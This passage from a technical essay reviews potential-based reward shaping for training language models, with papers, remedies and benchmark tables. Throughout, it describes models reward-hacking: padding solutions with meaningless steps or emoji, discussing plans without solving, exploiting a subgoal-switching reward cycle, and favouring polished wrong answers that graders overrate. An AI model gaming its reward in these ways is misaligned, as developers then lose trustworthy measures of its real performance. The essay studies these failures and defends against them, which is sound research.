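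Such a score is close to a potential, because it estimates whether the solution can still succeed. But Gao and colleagues first gave the model the full score at every step, like a flat bonus. The model learned to write many short, meaningless steps, some only a word or an emoji. One solution collected 146 units of reward this way. A correct answer was worth 5, so even at 0.13 each, 39 useless steps were worth more than solving the problem.

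The paper tests two remedies. Clipping subtracts a threshold from each step's score and replaces any positive result with zero, so steps that score below the threshold are penalized and the rest get nothing. Differencing, called Delta, rewards each step with its own score minus the next step's score. The next-to-last step keeps its full score, and the last step gets only the reward for a correct answer.

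Suppose a solution has three steps, and the first two score 0.8 and 0.9. Under Delta, they earn 0.8 − 0.9 = −0.1 and 0.9, which add up to 0.8. If the model inserts ten useless steps that each score 0.9, the added differences are all zero and the total is still 0.8. If each step earned its full score instead, the same padding would add 9 to the total.

The table shows the percentage of problems solved on MATH, a standard set of competition problems, when the model always chose its most likely next token.

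| Training reward | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Before training | 24.9% |
| Correct answer only | 30.6% |
| Correct answer plus full step scores | 11.2% |
| Correct answer plus clipped scores | 30.3% |
| Correct answer plus Delta | 30.7% |
| Correct answer plus both remedies | 31.4% |

The remedies prevented the damage but added little. Across six models, combining them changed this measure by −0.4 to +0.9 points compared with rewarding only correct answers.

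Delta also differs from the theorem's formula by subtracting the score of the next step, which the model hasn't written yet, instead of the potential of the state the model is leaving. Gao and colleagues prove that the rewards from any step through the last add up to that step's own score plus the reward for a correct answer. A model choosing between steps that score 0.9 and 0.3 therefore has a reason to prefer the first, even if both lead to the right answer equally often. The matching deduction applies to the previous step's reward, so it doesn't affect the choice. If a correct answer is worth 5, the 0.6 difference could offset a 12-point drop in the chance of success. Under the theorem's formula, rewards for later steps would cancel the 0.9 or the 0.3, so the scores wouldn't affect the choice.

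### What later work found

*Stop Summation* (2025) later reported the opposite problem too. Some models wrote about how to solve a problem without solving it, because the scoring model gave thinking steps especially high scores. Others put the whole solution into one step. The training method subtracted the group's average step reward at each step, so a response with more steps lost more in total. In one run with doubled step rewards, reward and accuracy collapsed after 365 training steps.

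Its remedy is to value a partial solution by the lowest score among the remaining steps instead of their sum, so adding filler steps can't raise the value. This method isn't potential-based, and it may still favor short solutions because they have fewer steps that could score badly.

According to the survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), several other studies found that models added unnecessary steps or used very few, with no gain in accuracy. Another survey, *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), warns that every added shaping term gives the model something new to exploit. The potential-based shaping theorem rules out such exploitation for optimal behavior, but only if all its conditions hold.

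### Methods that break the rule on purpose

Some recent methods use differences of potentials but give up the guarantee by design. *SHAPE* (Ai, Shan and colleagues, 2026) divides a solution into segments. After each segment, the model has to answer immediately several times, and the share of correct answers is the potential. The shaping reward has the usual form, but γ falls from 1 towards 0.9 as the segment gets longer. If the potential is 0.8 before and after a long segment, the shaping reward is 0.9 × 0.8 − 0.8 = −0.08. For a very short segment, it would be close to zero.

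This changes which solutions are best, because longer ones are penalized more. Ai and colleagues intend this effect, and they prove that a correct solution still always earns more than an incorrect one at the strength they used. On five math benchmarks, three small models averaged 2.6 to 3.8 points higher than with GRPO and used 23% to 32% fewer tokens. But when γ could fall to 0.7, the models cut their reasoning short and performance collapsed. The gains come partly from the new preference for short solutions, so they aren't evidence that the version of shaping that the theorem covers would help as much.

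Ai and colleagues also criticize an earlier method called MRT, which gives each segment extra credit equal to the final result minus the potential before that segment. They argue that a model could deliberately lower the potential in one segment to earn credit for recovering later. During MRT training, the share of segments that lowered the potential did spike. But by this formula, a segment gains nothing by lowering the potential, because its credit depends on the potential before it, so the spikes may have another cause.

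Hu and colleagues break a different condition. Their agents do long computer tasks, such as rebuilding a damaged sales database. A program compares the agent's files with known correct intermediate results and calculates a potential between 0 and 1. The agent receives a quarter of the change in potential each turn, and 1 for passing the final check. Because there is no discounting and the potential starts at 0, the shaping rewards add up to a quarter of the final potential.

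The theorem requires that final potential to be zero. The shaping rewards would then add up to zero for every attempt, so eight failed attempts would again have equal rewards. Safe shaping can help a learner that updates its estimates one step at a time, as in the corridor, but it adds nothing when a method compares only the total rewards of whole attempts.

Keeping the final potential lets the method rank failures by how far they got. No failed attempt can earn more than 0.25, while a successful one earns 1.25. But a policy that never succeeds can still earn a higher average training reward than one that sometimes does. A policy that succeeds 10% of the time and otherwise makes no progress averages 0.125, while one that always gets 60% of the way but never finishes averages 0.15.

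After training, the 27-billion-parameter model fully solved 28% of 18 computing and math tasks within five tries, up from 17% before training. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 also scored 28%. On a harder set of tasks, the model's first-try success rate rose from 4% to 10%, compared with 52% for Claude Opus 5.

To measure the effect of the shaping itself, they trained a smaller model in several ways. With potential differences it averaged 0.29, compared with 0.25 when only the final check earned reward, and each training step took about half as much computing time. Paying the potential itself on every turn also gave 0.29, but the agents took longer and more often ran out of space before submitting their work. This resembles the flat bonus, though that version also changed γ from 1 to 0. The model solved two of the 18 tasks within five tries with potential differences, and one with either alternative.

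Like Hu and colleagues, *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) keeps the final potential, but it also claims that its shaping preserves optimal behavior. Its potential is a model's score for the quality of the reasoning. Over a complete response, the shaping rewards add up to the score of the finished reasoning, when they should add up to a constant, so two correct answers can earn different totals. Developers may want to reward better reasoning, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that doing so leaves optimal behavior unchanged.

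### Learning from the good parts of failed attempts

*PGPO* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses potentials to evaluate single actions in tasks with many turns. It groups moments when different attempts at the same task led to the same observation, such as standing in front of a closed cabinet. The observation's potential is the average discounted return from all those moments.

Suppose the closed cabinet has a potential of 0.3, the open cabinet 0.6, and a countertop that doesn't help with the task 0.1. Opening the cabinet then gets +0.3 and going to the countertop gets −0.2, even if both attempts eventually fail. GRPO would give both actions the same credit in that case.

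Zheng and colleagues state that their method doesn't have the theorem's guarantee. They use the differences as credit for actions, not as rewards, and compare each one with the average for the same observation. Both actions above began at the closed cabinet, so its 0.3 cancels out and the comparison depends only on 0.6 and 0.1. No later step offsets the credit for opening the cabinet. The method is therefore only as reliable as its estimates, which can be wrong when few attempts reach an observation or when different situations look the same.

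The table gives success rates for a model with 1.5 billion parameters. ALFWorld contains text-based household tasks, and WebShop contains online shopping tasks. GiGPO and HGPO are earlier methods that also compare actions taken at matching observations.

| Method | ALFWorld, familiar kinds of task | ALFWorld, unfamiliar | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 72.8% | 70.1% | 56.8% |
| GiGPO | 90.2% | 84.8% | 66.5% |
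| HGPO | 92.8% | 90.2% | 71.5% |
| PGPO | 93.0% | 88.7% | 75.0% |

With a 7-billion-parameter model, PGPO again led on familiar tasks (96.5%) and on WebShop (79.1%), but on unfamiliar tasks it scored 90.8%, while GiGPO and HGPO both scored about 92%.

PGPO adds the potential differences to GiGPO's credit for each step, and gives the differences less weight on tasks that the model often solves. On familiar ALFWorld tasks, the differences alone reached 80.3% and the step credit alone 89.7%. Adding the two at full strength gave 87.6%, which is lower than the step credit alone, so the weighting was essential. The potentials helped on difficult tasks as a supplement to the actual results, but were a poor replacement for them.

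### When a model writes the reward

Language models can also design rewards for other learners. In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) had Claude Haiku code reward functions for agents in MiniGrid, a collection of small grid worlds. They didn't require the potential-based form, and they state that these rewards lack its guarantee of leaving optimal behavior unchanged.

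The model's first rewards often failed, either because they misused information from the game or because they gave so many small bonuses that the agent could collect a large total reward without finishing the task. In a task with a gap in a line of lava, agents succeeded 64% of the time without shaping but only 38% of the time with the model's first reward.

Wang and colleagues then ran short tests and sent the results back to the model with a diagnosis. One warning sign was a high shaped reward with a success rate below 20%. After up to three revisions, success on a task with a key and a locked door reached 97.6%, compared with 2.3% without shaping. Success on the lava task recovered only to 54%, still below the rate without shaping. Much of the benefit may come from warning the model about common mistakes. When models received the same warnings for their first attempt, revision showed no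 significant benefit in any of six comparisons across three models and two tasks, after correction for multiple tests.

If the model supplies a potential instead, its mistakes should slow learning without changing the best policy. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* relies on this to use a small model that often misjudges pictures. An earlier method, RL-VLM-F, used similar judgments directly as the reward, so errors could change the robot's goal. With the judgments as a potential, agents learned faster in simulated robot tasks, and more accurate judgments were linked to larger gains.

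*Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* has a language model divide a task into subgoals and score progress towards the current one. It claims that the best policy stays the same however wrong the scores are, but doesn't claim better performance. The best policy also stayed the same in a numerical test with potentials up to 20 times the size of the task reward.

However, that test didn't involve switching subgoals. In the full algorithm, both potentials in the shaping formula use the subgoal from before the move. Suppose picking up a key raises progress on "get the key" from 0.2 to 1, and the subgoal then changes to "open the door", with a progress score of 0.1. Ignoring discounting, the agent gains 0.8 for the key, but the next step subtracts only 0.1 instead of 1. If the agent drops the key, it loses 0.1, and if the planner then restores the old subgoal, the agent can earn 0.8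 again. This creates a positive cycle worth 0.7 per round. Calculating the new state's potential with the new subgoal fixes the problem, because the rewards in each round then add up to zero.

A guarantee for generated potentials therefore depends on the code around the model as well as the formula. Checking that code once is still easier than anticipating every way an agent could exploit a freely written reward. The guarantee doesn't replace the short tests Wang and colleagues ran, because a bad potential can keep an agent from learning within the available time.

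### When the final reward is wrong

Potential-based shaping preserves the policies that are best under the final reward, whether or not that reward measures what the developer wants. Suppose a grader gives 0.9 to a polished wrong answer and 0.8 to a plain correct one. Shaping lowers both totals by the same amount, so the wrong answer still scores 0.1 higher. In practice, a potential based on the grader's own scores could make things worse by guiding the model towards polished wrong answers sooner.

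Checking only the final answer leaves a similar gap, because a model can reach a correct answer through faulty reasoning. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) lists this among the common forms of reward hacking, meaning high reward without the intended behavior. To discourage it, developers have to change the objective, which safe shaping leaves unchanged.

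Hu and colleagues tried to make the final measure harder to exploit. They accepted a task only if 14 attempts to game its progress score all earned zero, and they kept the grading programs separate from the files the agent could see.

By contrast, Yi and Song used the same scoring procedure to train their controller and to evaluate it. The procedure tested programs by running them, but on other tasks a scorer judged answers without a reference answer. If the scorer gave high scores to convincing mistakes, the controller could learn to produce them, and its measured performance would rise. Developers would need a separate check, such as a comparison with known answers, to detect the problem.
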